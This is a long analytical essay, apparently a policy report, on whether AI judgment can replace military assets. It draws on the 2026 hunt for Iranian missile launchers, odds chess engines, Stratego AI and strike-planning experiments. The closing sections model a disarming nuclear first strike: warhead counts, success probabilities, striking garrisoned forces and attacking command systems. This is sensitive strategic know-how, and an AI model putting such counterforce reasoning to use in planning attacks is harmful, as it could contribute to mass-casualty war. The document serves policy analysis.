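The United States and Israel jointly carried out strikes on Iran from 28 February 2026 until a ceasefire on 8 April. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026) describes launchers hidden in barns, in thickets and under bridges across the country. Once a launcher came out to fire, its crew had minutes to escape the drones and satellites overhead.

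Launches fell much further than in 1991. The Jerusalem Post reported 100 missiles on the first day of the war, then 20 to 25 a day, and about a dozen by the end of the first week. By day 14, according to a summary of CSIS figures in Small Wars Journal, missile launches had fallen by as much as 90 per cent and drone launches by 95 per cent. But Iran kept firing. Military analysts cited by RFE/RL counted 20 to 30 ballistic missiles a day, more than the Jerusalem Post reported, probably because they included those fired at the Gulf states.

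The number of launchers is much less certain. An Israeli official quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *The War in Iran* thought Iran had started with 410 to 440. NDTV's *Iran's Missile War* cites an estimate of about 480 from the Alma Research Centre, an Israeli institute. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is about twice Iraq's whole mobile launcher force in 1991.

CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* and The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) give Israeli claims about Iran's launcher losses from mid-March. Ynet's *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes* and Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. officials say Iran retains significant military capability despite heavy losses* give Israeli and American estimates from roughly the last week of the campaign and afterward.

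| When | Who made the estimate | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 March | Israeli military | 75% destroyed | The Jerusalem Post |
| 12 March | Israeli military | About two-thirds destroyed | The Express Tribune |
| 15 March | Israeli military | 70% disabled | CSIS |
| Early April | Israeli officials | 25% working, leaving out buried launchers | Ynet |
| End of the campaign | Israeli military | 330 of 470 destroyed or disabled (70%) | Defence Industry Europe |
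| Early April | US intelligence | About half intact | Ynet |
| After the ceasefire | US officials | About 60% intact | Defence Industry Europe |

By Israel's figures, the hunt achieved nearly all of its results in the first week or so. Israel put the share of launchers disabled at 75 per cent on about 8 March and 70 per cent a month later, after thousands more strikes. Either the remaining launchers were much harder to find, or Iran was repairing and digging out launchers about as fast as the attackers disabled them.

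The American estimates are not independent, since the United States was one of the attackers. But they contradicted the American government's public claims, so the analysts had little reason to understate the damage. *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), from FDD, a Washington institute that supported the strikes, also concludes that Iran lost about half of its launchers. It adds that nobody knows how many of those were destroyed rather than damaged or out of reach.

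The Israeli and American estimates may differ mostly because the Israelis counted undamaged launchers trapped behind collapsed tunnel entrances as losses. If Iran started with 470 launchers, the Israeli figures leave roughly 120 to 140 that still worked, while the American ones leave 235 to 280 intact. Trapped launchers could account for the difference of about 100 to 160, in which case the attackers destroyed 40 to 50 per cent of the force.

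Iran may have recovered many of the trapped launchers. By early May, according to classified American assessments described in the Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), Iran had regained access to most of its missile sites, launchers and underground facilities, including 30 of its 33 sites along the Strait of Hormuz. The American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, called press reports about how many missiles Iran still had "not accurate", but gave no figure of his own.

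The aircrews' false claims in 1991 are a reason to doubt the Israeli count. However, Hvylya's *Israel Claims 300 Missile Launchers Destroyed* notes that the attackers released dozens of videos of strikes on launchers, and a drone that follows a vehicle from its base gives better evidence than a jet passing at night. Estimates of Iran's missile stock have also been inconsistent. In June, President Donald Trump said Iran had about 21 per cent of its missile capacity left, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Only 21% of Iran's missile capacity left, Donald Trump says*. In November, the same newspaper's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reported that American intelligence believed Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, and that even the lower figure was more than half of the pre-war stock. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, warned that such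 estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

### The reported role of AI

AI reportedly played a part in the 2026 hunt, but the reports do not show how large a part. This Is Beirut's *Has Iran Been Militarily Exposed?* cites unnamed security experts who believe that constant satellite surveillance, better airborne sensors and AI-assisted target analysis have greatly shortened the time between detecting a launcher and striking it. The experts give no times and do not separate the effect of AI from that of the satellites and sensors.

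The claim is plausible. Dozens of drones produce far more video than people can watch, and software that spots a launcher at once saves minutes when the area to search grows with the square of the delay. But nobody has published a comparison of strikes made with and without AI. Hvylya reports that the analyst Fabian Hoffmann credits the results to intelligence gathered before the war about launcher bases and the routes out of them, and to a presumably large number of drones that Iran could do little against. AI may still have helped to interpret that intelligence and the drones' video.

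### Why the hunters did better in Iran

The difference came from how much ground the hunters needed to watch, not from the total size of the area. Iran covers about 636,000 square miles, more than twenty times the area that special forces were meant to search in western Iraq. But Iraq had moved its launchers to hiding places months before the bombing, while many of Iran's began the war in or near bases that the attackers had already identified. The search for those launchers began at a known tunnel entrance or road. The slow progress after the first week suggests that launchers that had already left were much harder to find.

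The attackers controlled the air in all three campaigns, but in 1991 their sensors were mostly on crewed aircraft that had to leave to refuel, and the few specialized surveillance aircraft were also needed for other missions. Drones over Iran could stay for many hours. If a drone is already following a launcher when it fires, the delay is close to zero and there is no area to search. This was probably the most important change in assets since 1991, though it depended on Iran being unable to shoot the drones down.

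The Iraqi launcher crews were skilled. They had fired 203 Scuds at Iran in the 1980s, and in 1991 they hid well, used decoys and kept off the radio. Tank crews from the same army made elementary mistakes at 73 Easting, so a military can be good at hiding even if it fights badly. Iranian crews also dispersed and hid, but their force depended on tunnels whose entrances an attacker could close. Israeli intelligence reported that some crews were demoralized, deserting or refusing orders, though Israel had an interest in spreading that story.

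Extra time helped the hunters less than might be expected. The Coalition had 43 days in 1991, and Iraq was firing more often at the end than in the middle. Israel had twelve days in June 2025. According to *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out*, published in March 2026 by JINSA, an American institute that favours close military ties with Israel, Iran was losing launchers faster than it had in June 2025. The attackers in 2026 had both American help and experience from the 2025 war, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

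### Suppressing launches and destroying launchers

A launcher might not fire today because a bomb has destroyed it, its tunnel is blocked, its crew is hiding from a drone, or commanders are saving missiles. All four reduce the launch rate equally, but only destroying the launcher reliably stops it from firing next month.

Israel's figures suggest that the other causes mattered a good deal. If a quarter of the launchers were left on 8 March and had kept firing at the first day's rate, Iran would have fired about 25 missiles a day. It fired about a dozen, so the surviving launchers were firing about half as often as on the first day. If the American estimate that half were intact is closer to the truth, they were firing about a quarter as often.

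The hunters also relied on launches to show them where the launchers were, and JINSA points out that every day Iran fired gave them more chances to find the rest. If the hunters have a chance *q* of destroying a launcher after each launch, it will fire 1/*q* missiles on average before they destroy it, or five if *q* is 0.2. Even if *q* is 1, every launcher still fires once, so a force of 470 launchers fires 470 missiles. A state that wants to prevent any retaliation has to destroy the launchers before they fire, without the flash that shows where they are.

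No attacker in these three wars came near that standard. In 1991 the chance of finding a launcher before it fired was "very close to nil", according to the Survey. In 2026 the attackers chose when to start, knew many of the bases and had drones overhead, but Iran still fired about 100 missiles on the first day. NDTV reported in mid-March that Iran still had about 100 working launchers and that the attackers were destroying two or three a day. At that rate, destroying the rest would have taken five to seven weeks even if Iran had replaced none.

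The military blogger secretaryrofdefenserock argues in *Square Peg in a Round Hole* that the campaign in Iran ran into the same structural problem as the Scud hunt and the Allied bombing of German missile sites in the Second World War. Hoffmann treats the Iran campaign as a success and the 1991 Scud hunt as a failure. Both views are defensible, because Hoffmann is judging a campaign to reduce missile fire, while the blogger is asking whether air power can eliminate a mobile force. Israel could live with a dozen conventional missiles a day for a few weeks, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the first day's fire would have been a disaster.

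## How far machine skill makes up for missing pieces in games and trials

In the wars described so far, one side's judgment never changed while everything else stayed the same. Chess comes closer to that, because a stronger player can "give odds" by removing one of their own pieces before the game. The result shows how much material the extra skill can replace. Chess programs, called engines, have been too strong for any human in ordinary games for about twenty years, so they can give odds even to the best players.

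### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

Leela Chess Zero is a free engine that learned chess by playing against itself. Since late 2023, volunteers have run versions of it online that start games without a knight, a rook or a queen. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs them on his home computers, has published many of the results.

A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. Players usually need a rating of 2500 to become a grandmaster, and the best in the world are a little above 2800.

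The table combines figures from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), and Kaufman's exchange with Blass in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). In the queen-for-knight games, the engine started without its queen and the human started without a knight.

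| Engine's handicap | Time for each human | Opponent | Engine's wins, draws and losses | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 8, 1, 0 | 94% |
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight | 60 min + 30 s a move | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin, rated 2473 | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
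| Rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | 17 players in Jerusalem, average 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 14 points to 20 | 41% |
| Queen | 1 min | Online players rated over 3000 at this speed | 338, 50, 58 | 81% |

The engine needs only a second or two a move, so slower games mainly help the human. Without a rook, it performed like a player rated 2909 in three-minute games and 2321 in ninety-minute games. Kaufman puts the difference at about 600 points, but humans play about 500 points better in slow games anyway, so the handicap itself explains only about 100. He estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2400 would break even against the engine without a rook, and one rated about 2600 would break even against it without a knight. Without its queen, the engine can barely compete with the best players even in one-minute games.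 According to Kaufman, they come out ahead if they get a second minute or an extra second per move.

Playing well with a piece missing is partly a separate skill from playing ordinary chess well. In March 2024 the engine played without a knight against the grandmaster David Navara and lost by six wins to two, with two draws. That December, after volunteers had trained a network specially for odds games, it beat Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, by six wins to one, with seven draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports both results. The engine's score rose from 30 to 68 per cent, or about 280 rating points, though 24 games are too few for a precise figure. Because the engine was missing a knight in both matches, the comparison is about as clean a measure as chess offers of how much better judgment helps when the pieces stay the same.

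Online results probably overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games on the website Lichess, suggests that people who start winning stop playing or choose a harder handicap, while those who lose keep trying. Humans also tend to copy the engine's fast pace. The Jerusalem games, which had prize money and safeguards against cheating, are better evidence.

### How an engine wins from a lost position

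An ordinary chess engine looks ahead through its own possible moves and the opponent's replies, concentrating on the replies that would hurt it most. That makes sense against an equal opponent. But an engine that starts without its queen will lose if its opponent replies correctly, so it needs to find moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly.

In *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), an engine playing without its queen won 35 per cent of games against a fixed opponent when it examined 800 positions a move, but only 25 per cent when it examined 20,000. Beyond a certain point, more calculation made it play like an ordinary engine, which works less well with a piece missing.

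In Joshi's remedy, the engine examines the opponent's replies in the usual way only up to a small number of positions. After that it picks replies at random, in proportion to how much of the search each had received by then. The simulated opponent therefore keeps making the mistakes of a shallow search, while the engine searches its own moves deeply. With this change the engine won 58 per cent of games at 800 positions and 82 per cent at 20,000. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 rating points against humans online.

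Training reinforces this. As Marcogio9 explains, the odds networks learned from games against an engine that imitates strong human players. The resulting style looks odd. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes the engine retreating a knight to avoid a trade, even though this worsens its position, and choosing pawn structures that few humans have studied.

Kaufman thinks some of this would be right against any opponent. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), he argues that a player who is behind should avoid even trades, because it is better to be down nine to eight than five to four. The rest works because humans have trouble with complicated positions. In Jerusalem, nobody beat the rookless engine with an accuracy below 97 per cent on Lichess's measure of move quality, and some people lost with 92 per cent.

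### Where the advantage runs out

Against perfect play, a missing rook loses the game. An odds engine wins back material only through its opponents' mistakes, so its results should get worse as opponents make fewer. In 2021 the chess programmer Ed Schröder tested this by having two engines give odds to groups of weaker engines. Blass (2021), in *Komodo-Dragon-2 vs Stockfish 14 at knight odss*, quotes the scores for Komodo Dragon 2, the better of the two at giving odds.

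| Komodo's missing piece | Against engines rated 2300 | Against 2500 | Against 2700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90% | 74% | 56% |
| Bishop | 82% | 68% | 47% |
| Rook | 73% | 53% | 26% |
| Queen | 9% | 4% | 1% |

The other engine, Stockfish 14, is usually stronger in ordinary chess but did worse at every handicap. Playing without a knight, it scored only 29 per cent against the 2700 group.

Schröder did not test opponents as strong as Komodo, but the trend suggests that an equally good engine with an extra rook would win nearly every game. Playing for an opponent's mistakes can also backfire. When the engine played itself in one of Joshi's games, his method turned a level position into a lost one by choosing a move that looked fine at a quick glance. Kaufman's tests suggest that the opponent's strength matters more than whether it is human. He found little difference between giving odds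 to a human rated 2500 and giving them to an equally strong program trained on human games.

The engine also needs enough pieces to create threats. One commenter on the Lichess analysis, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, beat the engine within about ten tries when it started without its bishops and knights. With so few pieces left, the engine had few possible moves, and the novice could check that each one was harmless. The same engine beats grandmasters when it is missing only one knight, so skill and material seem to multiply rather than add. A skilled attacker with very few sensors and weapons may be similarly limited.

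### Inferring hidden pieces

Stratego is a better model than chess for the search for missile launchers because its players, unlike chess players, have to reason about what is hidden. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type becomes visible only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a program called DeepNash reached the top three on Gravon, an online platform for the game, in 2022, but the best humans were still better.

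*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human Stratego players. Ataraxos first learned by playing against itself. The researchers then used those games, for which they had every piece's identity, to train a second network to guess the hidden pieces from what a player could see. During a game, Ataraxos uses this network to generate many plausible versions of the opponent's army, plays out its candidate moves against each one, and shifts its choice towards the moves that do best on average.

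Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, whom another veteran of the game calls the best player ever. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Both sides had the same pieces and rules. Niemeijer's one advantage was that he could study the program over three weeks, while it could not adapt to him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Its training cost a few thousand dollars.

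This is strong evidence that a machine can draw far better conclusions than an expert from the same observations. But Stratego hides only what the pieces are, not where they are, as if a searcher knew the location of every truck in Iran and only had to work out which ones carried missiles. Stratego players must also move a piece every turn, which reveals information, while a launcher crew can sit in a barn for a week.

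Generals.io is an online strategy game that also hides positions. Players start with equal forces, see only the squares near their own territory, and win by capturing the enemy's general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18 after a week of training on four graphics chips. It won 74 and 64 per cent of those games, so the best humans still won a good share. I don't know of any match in either game in which the machine started with fewer pieces. These results therefore show that better inference wins when forces are equal, but not how much missing material it could replace.

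### Air combat and battle plans

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged simulated dogfights between programs and an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, beat the pilot five fights to none. Both sides flew the same simulated F-16 and could use only its gun. But the program received its opponent's exact position from the simulator, while the pilot had to look for the other aircraft through a headset. Better information and faster reactions may explain much of the result. In 2023 an AI flew a real, modified F-16 against one flown by a human pilot, but the Air Force did not publish who won.

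The Air Force's 2025 DASH planning experiments came closer to isolating judgment. In the second one, human staff and software received the same targets, aircraft and weapons and had to plan the strikes. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds. Some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Developers had only two weeks to write the programs, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes one case in which a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent.

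In the third experiment, 97 per cent of the best software's plans were viable, while humans took about 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. These figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account that compares the best machine results with typical human ones. The simulation could not fully include weather, which had caused some earlier errors, so the organisers added its effects by hand.

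A "viable" plan is one that could work, and Henley gives no figures for how many targets the plans would have destroyed. If staff officers can spot their own bad plans, software that makes fewer of them mostly saves time. If they can't, raising the viable share from 48 to 97 per cent roughly doubles the number of sound plans. That is a large gain for a change of software, but far less than a force with a tenth of the weapons it needs would require. The time saved could matter more, because a Scud launcher that covers five miles in ten minutes covers eight in the 16 minutes the human staff needed. But the planners already had a list of targets, so the experiments did not test whether software could find any.

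### Practice runs and opponents' mistakes

Game programs get a lot of practice under exactly the rules they will face. The simulator for Generals.io produces more than 40 million frames a second on one chip. Sokota and colleagues expect their method to work on problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators". A state planning to attack another's missile force could build a fast simulator but would have trouble making it accurate. It would have to guess how the other side's crews hide, and a program trained on wrong guesses would learn to exploit habits the crews don't have.

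The other difficulty is that launcher crews may make fewer mistakes than chess players. A chess player a rook ahead has to find good moves for hours in positions the engine has made as confusing as possible. A crew can prepare for months, rehearse a few simple procedures and then do very little. That is more like a slow game than a three-minute one, and the engine's rating is about 600 points lower in slow games. A rival with its own AI could also check its procedures for patterns before an attacker found them. Crews would still make some mistakes, as even the best engines do, and untrained troops make many, as the Iraqis did at 73 Easting. But an attacker can't count on mistakes, and it usually won't know in advance whether its opponent will make many or few.

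Surprise favours the attacker. Xiong lost to the engine on the first day and beat it only after more practice, whereas a state hit by a disarming strike has had no practice against the real attacker. Chess players have also learned to beat the engine by studying it. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a win with an opening line about 250 years old.

A defender in a nuclear war, however, needs only the equivalent of a draw: enough weapons left to retaliate. Players in the queen-for-knight games said that draws were fairly easy to get, and in Jerusalem some people drew with an accuracy of 94 per cent or less.

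## What a disarming nuclear strike would ask of better judgment

A nuclear strike that destroys 95 of a rival's 100 launchers still leaves five that can each destroy a city, whereas a general who destroys 95 of an enemy's 100 tanks has won.

### Five launchers out of a hundred

Suppose an attacker has the same chance *p* of finding and destroying each of *n* launchers, and success against one launcher makes success against the next neither more nor less likely. On average *n*(1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none does is *pⁿ*. With 100 launchers:

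| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that no more than two survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 97.5% | 2.5 | 8% | 54% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

An AI that raised the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher from 95 to 97.5 per cent would halve the misses, but at least one of 100 launchers would still survive more than nine times out of ten. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker can miss only about one launcher in a thousand. If the defender then builds another 100 launchers, that chance drops to 82 per cent.

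The same AI looks much more useful to a government that would accept two enemy launchers surviving its strike. Specialists have long disagreed about whether a government should accept that. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that most academics see little point in destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons, because the rest would still devastate the United States. Supporters of the rival view, "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, think that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, argues that a disarming strike has to leave no working warheads, since even one could do unacceptable damage.

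Missile defence could make a few surviving enemy weapons easier to accept. Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a first strike is viable only with missile defence. But Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* counts only 44 American interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If five missiles survived with four warheads each, the United States could fire two interceptors at each of the 20 warheads, and about four would still get through. One surviving submarine might carry 200 warheads, far more than 44 interceptors could stop.

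The attacker would also need good reason to believe that it had a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. If a system succeeds in all *N* tests, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*N*. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand with that confidence therefore takes about 3,000 successes in a row, against launchers that hide as the enemy's do.

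The political scientist James Fearon makes a broader version of this argument in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A disarming strike would happen once and involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse together. Fearon can't see how even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work, could reliably estimate its odds of success. The number of steps matters less than Fearon implies, because an attacker can send a second warhead in case the first fails. But that uses up warheads, and it doesn't help if the planners are wrong about where a launcher is.

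### Finding, reaching and destroying

To destroy a launcher, an attacker has to find it, get a weapon there before it moves or fires, and have the weapon work. The chance of doing all three is the product of the chances of each step:

*p* = *p*(find) × *p*(reach in time) × *p*(destroy)

If each of the three steps succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys 94 per cent of the launchers on average, and the chance of destroying all of 100 launchers is 0.2 per cent. If an AI finds every launcher but the other two steps don't improve, the attacker destroys 96 per cent on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is still under 2 per cent. To destroy 99.9 per cent on average, the attacker would need each step to succeed about 99.97 per cent of the time.

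Better judgment could help most with finding launchers. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. Photographs from military parades could help train software to recognize launchers. Loss describes a calculation by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that 20 radar satellites could watch at least 90 per cent of North Korea's roads, on up to 50 passes a day. Eight well-placed drones would raise coverage to about 97 per cent and make it continuous.

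Lieber and Press assumed that an attacker with a launcher in its radar data would recognize it. Loss objects that this leaves out the hard part, recognizing launchers, which is what an AI would do. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a million other trucks, and software recognizes 99 per cent of the launchers but mistakes one truck in a thousand for a launcher. It will flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 trucks, so the attacker needs about 1,100 warheads to hit every flagged vehicle. If better software mistakes only one truck in 10,000, about 200 warheads are enough.

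In this example, better judgment saves 900 warheads by removing false alarms, without any new sensor, so it can make up for scarce weapons in some cases. But complete success requires finding every launcher, and the better software still misses one in a hundred, which leaves only a 37 per cent chance that it misses none.

Even perfect software would also be limited to what the sensors record. The drones can see 97 per cent of the roads, so if 50 North Korean launchers were scattered over them at random, there would be a 22 per cent chance that every launcher was in view. If crews worked out which valleys the radar couldn't see into, they would go there, and the chance would be lower still.

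Better judgment helps an attacker hit a mobile launcher mainly by saving time. Suppose a launcher drives at 30 miles an hour, analysts take five minutes to spot it, and a missile takes another ten to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere in an area of 177 square miles. If one warhead destroys any truck within about 12.5 square miles, the attacker needs at least 15 warheads to be sure of hitting it. An AI that spots the launcher immediately cuts the area to 79 square miles and the number of warheads to about 7. Better judgment can't cut the number much further, because the missile still takes ten minutes to arrive.

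The last step depends mostly on the weapon. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, by Lieber and Press, gives a warhead from an American submarine about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance now. If warheads succeed or fail independently, a 99 per cent chance of destroying one silo took 49 warheads in 1985 and takes 2 today. The improvement came from better submarine navigation and missile guidance, so it is a gain in assets.

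A disarming strike leaves planners hardly any time to save warheads by checking the results of one wave before firing the next, as a good staff would in an ordinary bombing campaign. To destroy each of 100 silos with 99.9 per cent probability, an attacker could fire three such warheads at every silo, or 300 in all. If it instead fired one at each silo, then one at each survivor, and then one at each silo still intact, it would need about 111 on average. Pimpale estimates that missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, and that the defending government would need more than fifteen to assess the attack and order a response. That would give the attacker time for one wave and perhaps a second.

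### Failures that many targets share

The table assumes that what happens to one launcher does not affect the others. In a real attack, a warning that reaches the enemy's high command can reach every crew, and software that misreads one kind of camouflage net will misread it everywhere.

An attacker can be more likely to destroy every launcher if its failures tend to happen together. Suppose the planners don't know whether the enemy has discovered how their software recognizes launchers. The strike will destroy each launcher with 99.9 per cent probability if the enemy hasn't, and with 90.1 per cent probability if it has. If both cases are equally likely, the attacker still destroys 95 of 100 launchers on average, as in the second row of the table. But the chance that none survives is now about 45 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent, because most of the failures occur in the bad case. An attacker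 who needs complete success would therefore prefer this gamble, although about ten launchers will survive in the bad case.

Planners who leave out shared failures overestimate the attacker's chance of success. Suppose they have correctly measured a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and so expect a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. If there is also a one in ten chance that the enemy sees the missiles coming and fires before they land, the true chance of complete success is 81 per cent. Better searching would not reduce the risk that the enemy fires first.

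An AI could itself cause many assessments to be wrong in the same way. Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, warn that an enemy could redesign its launchers to fool image-recognition software or tamper with the software's training data. Copies of one program tend to make the same mistake, while human analysts make many different ones. An attacker could compare the answers of several differently designed programs, but they would all rely on the same pictures.

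A defender's weapons also share weaknesses, and an attacker who exploited one could do far better than the table suggests. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that, as far as the public knows, only the president can order an American nuclear launch, so killing the president might delay retaliation. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack on the enemy's command networks is the most plausible way for AI to matter here, because it could give the attacker time to hunt down the remaining weapons.

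But a nuclear command system has many backups. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems. British submarines carry a letter with the prime minister's orders to the captain in case Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. The attacker also can't test its malicious software on the real network, because the test might look like the start of an attack. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened states to give more officers the power to launch, or to build automatic systems of their own. Both would make the weapons harder to disable and an accidental nuclear war more likely.

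Routine seems the easiest weakness to exploit. According to Pimpale, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, and most countries keep only some of their missile submarines at sea. In an attack without warning, most of the force would therefore be at known locations, with many weapons at each. The attacker would have to locate only a few submarines and strike everything else before the defender could respond. If five submarines were at sea, it would need about a 98 per cent chance against each to have a 90 per cent chance of getting them all, compared with 99.9 per cent against each of a hundred scattered launchers.

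Choosing when to strike requires no extra forces, so timing is the strongest case for judgment as a substitute for assets. But nothing public suggests that any navy can find modern submarines at sea 98 times out of 100. A government also has the least reason to gamble on nuclear war in calm times. Fearon thinks that a planned first strike is unlikely, and that the greater danger is a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. In such a crisis, the launchers would probably have already left their garrisons.

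### Replacing assets and producing them

The published debate about AI and nuclear forces is hard to follow partly because participants mean different things by AI's contribution. Lieber and Press are pessimistic about nuclear arsenals, but only partly because of AI. States protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. In the Belfer Center brief, Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have weakened hardening, better sensors are weakening concealment, and cuts since the Cold War have reduced the numbers. They list AI among several advances that add to these trends. They expect the strongest states to keep survivable forces and weaker states with small arsenals to struggle to do so.

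Their best historical evidence comes from submarines. At times during the Cold War, they write, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at this between the 1960s and the 1980s, but says that it never came close to being capable of a disarming strike. Soviet submarines were noisy, and to reach the open ocean they had to pass through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet navy was also slow to change its equipment and how it used its submarines. The episode shows that a great power can fail badly at hiding its submarines for years. It is weaker evidence for what judgment alone can do, because much of the American advantage came from geography and quieter submarines.

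Pimpale makes a stronger claim for AI. He argues that disarming strikes have been out of reach because the necessary equipment costs too much, and that AI-assisted engineering could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend far more than the attacker. If the interceptor costs $100,000, the state building missiles can't keep up. The leading state could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with radar satellites that detect the wakes of submarines and laser satellites that might see up to 200 metres below the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow the submarines that the satellites found. He estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build all this.

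The tenfold saving is the weakest part of the argument. Pimpale's evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by roughly a half to two-thirds, a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of the remaining costs, which are mostly manufacturing and parts. Pimpale replies that engineering and testing make parts expensive too. A device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000 although its components cost a few thousand, and most of the difference is engineering and testing. He may be right, but testing takes time as well as thought, and he accepts that a very capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run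 its experiments.

Whatever the right figure is, his argument is about producing assets. In the notation used earlier, the number of survivors *S*(*J*, *A*) falls because *A* grows. The argument would give no reason for confidence to a state that had a brilliant AI but only today's satellites and missiles.

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani doubt that either route leads to a reliable first strike. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it, though it arrives distorted. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. Searchers would need huge numbers of underwater drones, most of which have little endurance. The defender could jam their signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Launcher crews could put nets over roads, build decoys or drive faster. Few of these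 measures require the defender to have good AI.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident if AI improves faster than rivals can react. Winter-Levy also points out that secrecy favours judgment over assets. Rivals will see and respond if a state fills the ocean with sensors or puts thousands of interceptors in orbit, but they may never know if it becomes much better at reading the data it already collects. So although the gains from better judgment are probably smaller than those from new assets, the defender has less chance to cancel them.

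Loss and Johnson considered this second case in 2019, asking whether image recognition could find launchers in data that satellites and drones already supply. They thought it couldn't do so reliably enough, but several of their reasons no longer hold. They wrote that AI lacked the capacity for conjecture and could not transfer what it learned to new problems, but AI systems have since made discoveries in mathematics and physics. To illustrate the limits of computing, they noted that finding the shortest route through 120 cities by checking every route would take longer than the age of the universe. But good algorithms don't check every route, and they have found the shortest one through tens of thousands of cities.

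Their point about information holds up better. An enemy can make an ordinary truck look like a launcher or a launcher look like an ordinary truck. If the two look identical in photographs, no program can tell them apart from the pictures alone, though one with other clues, such as where the truck spent the previous night, might. Loss and Johnson also point out that only a real attack could fully validate the software, and better AI doesn't reduce that problem.

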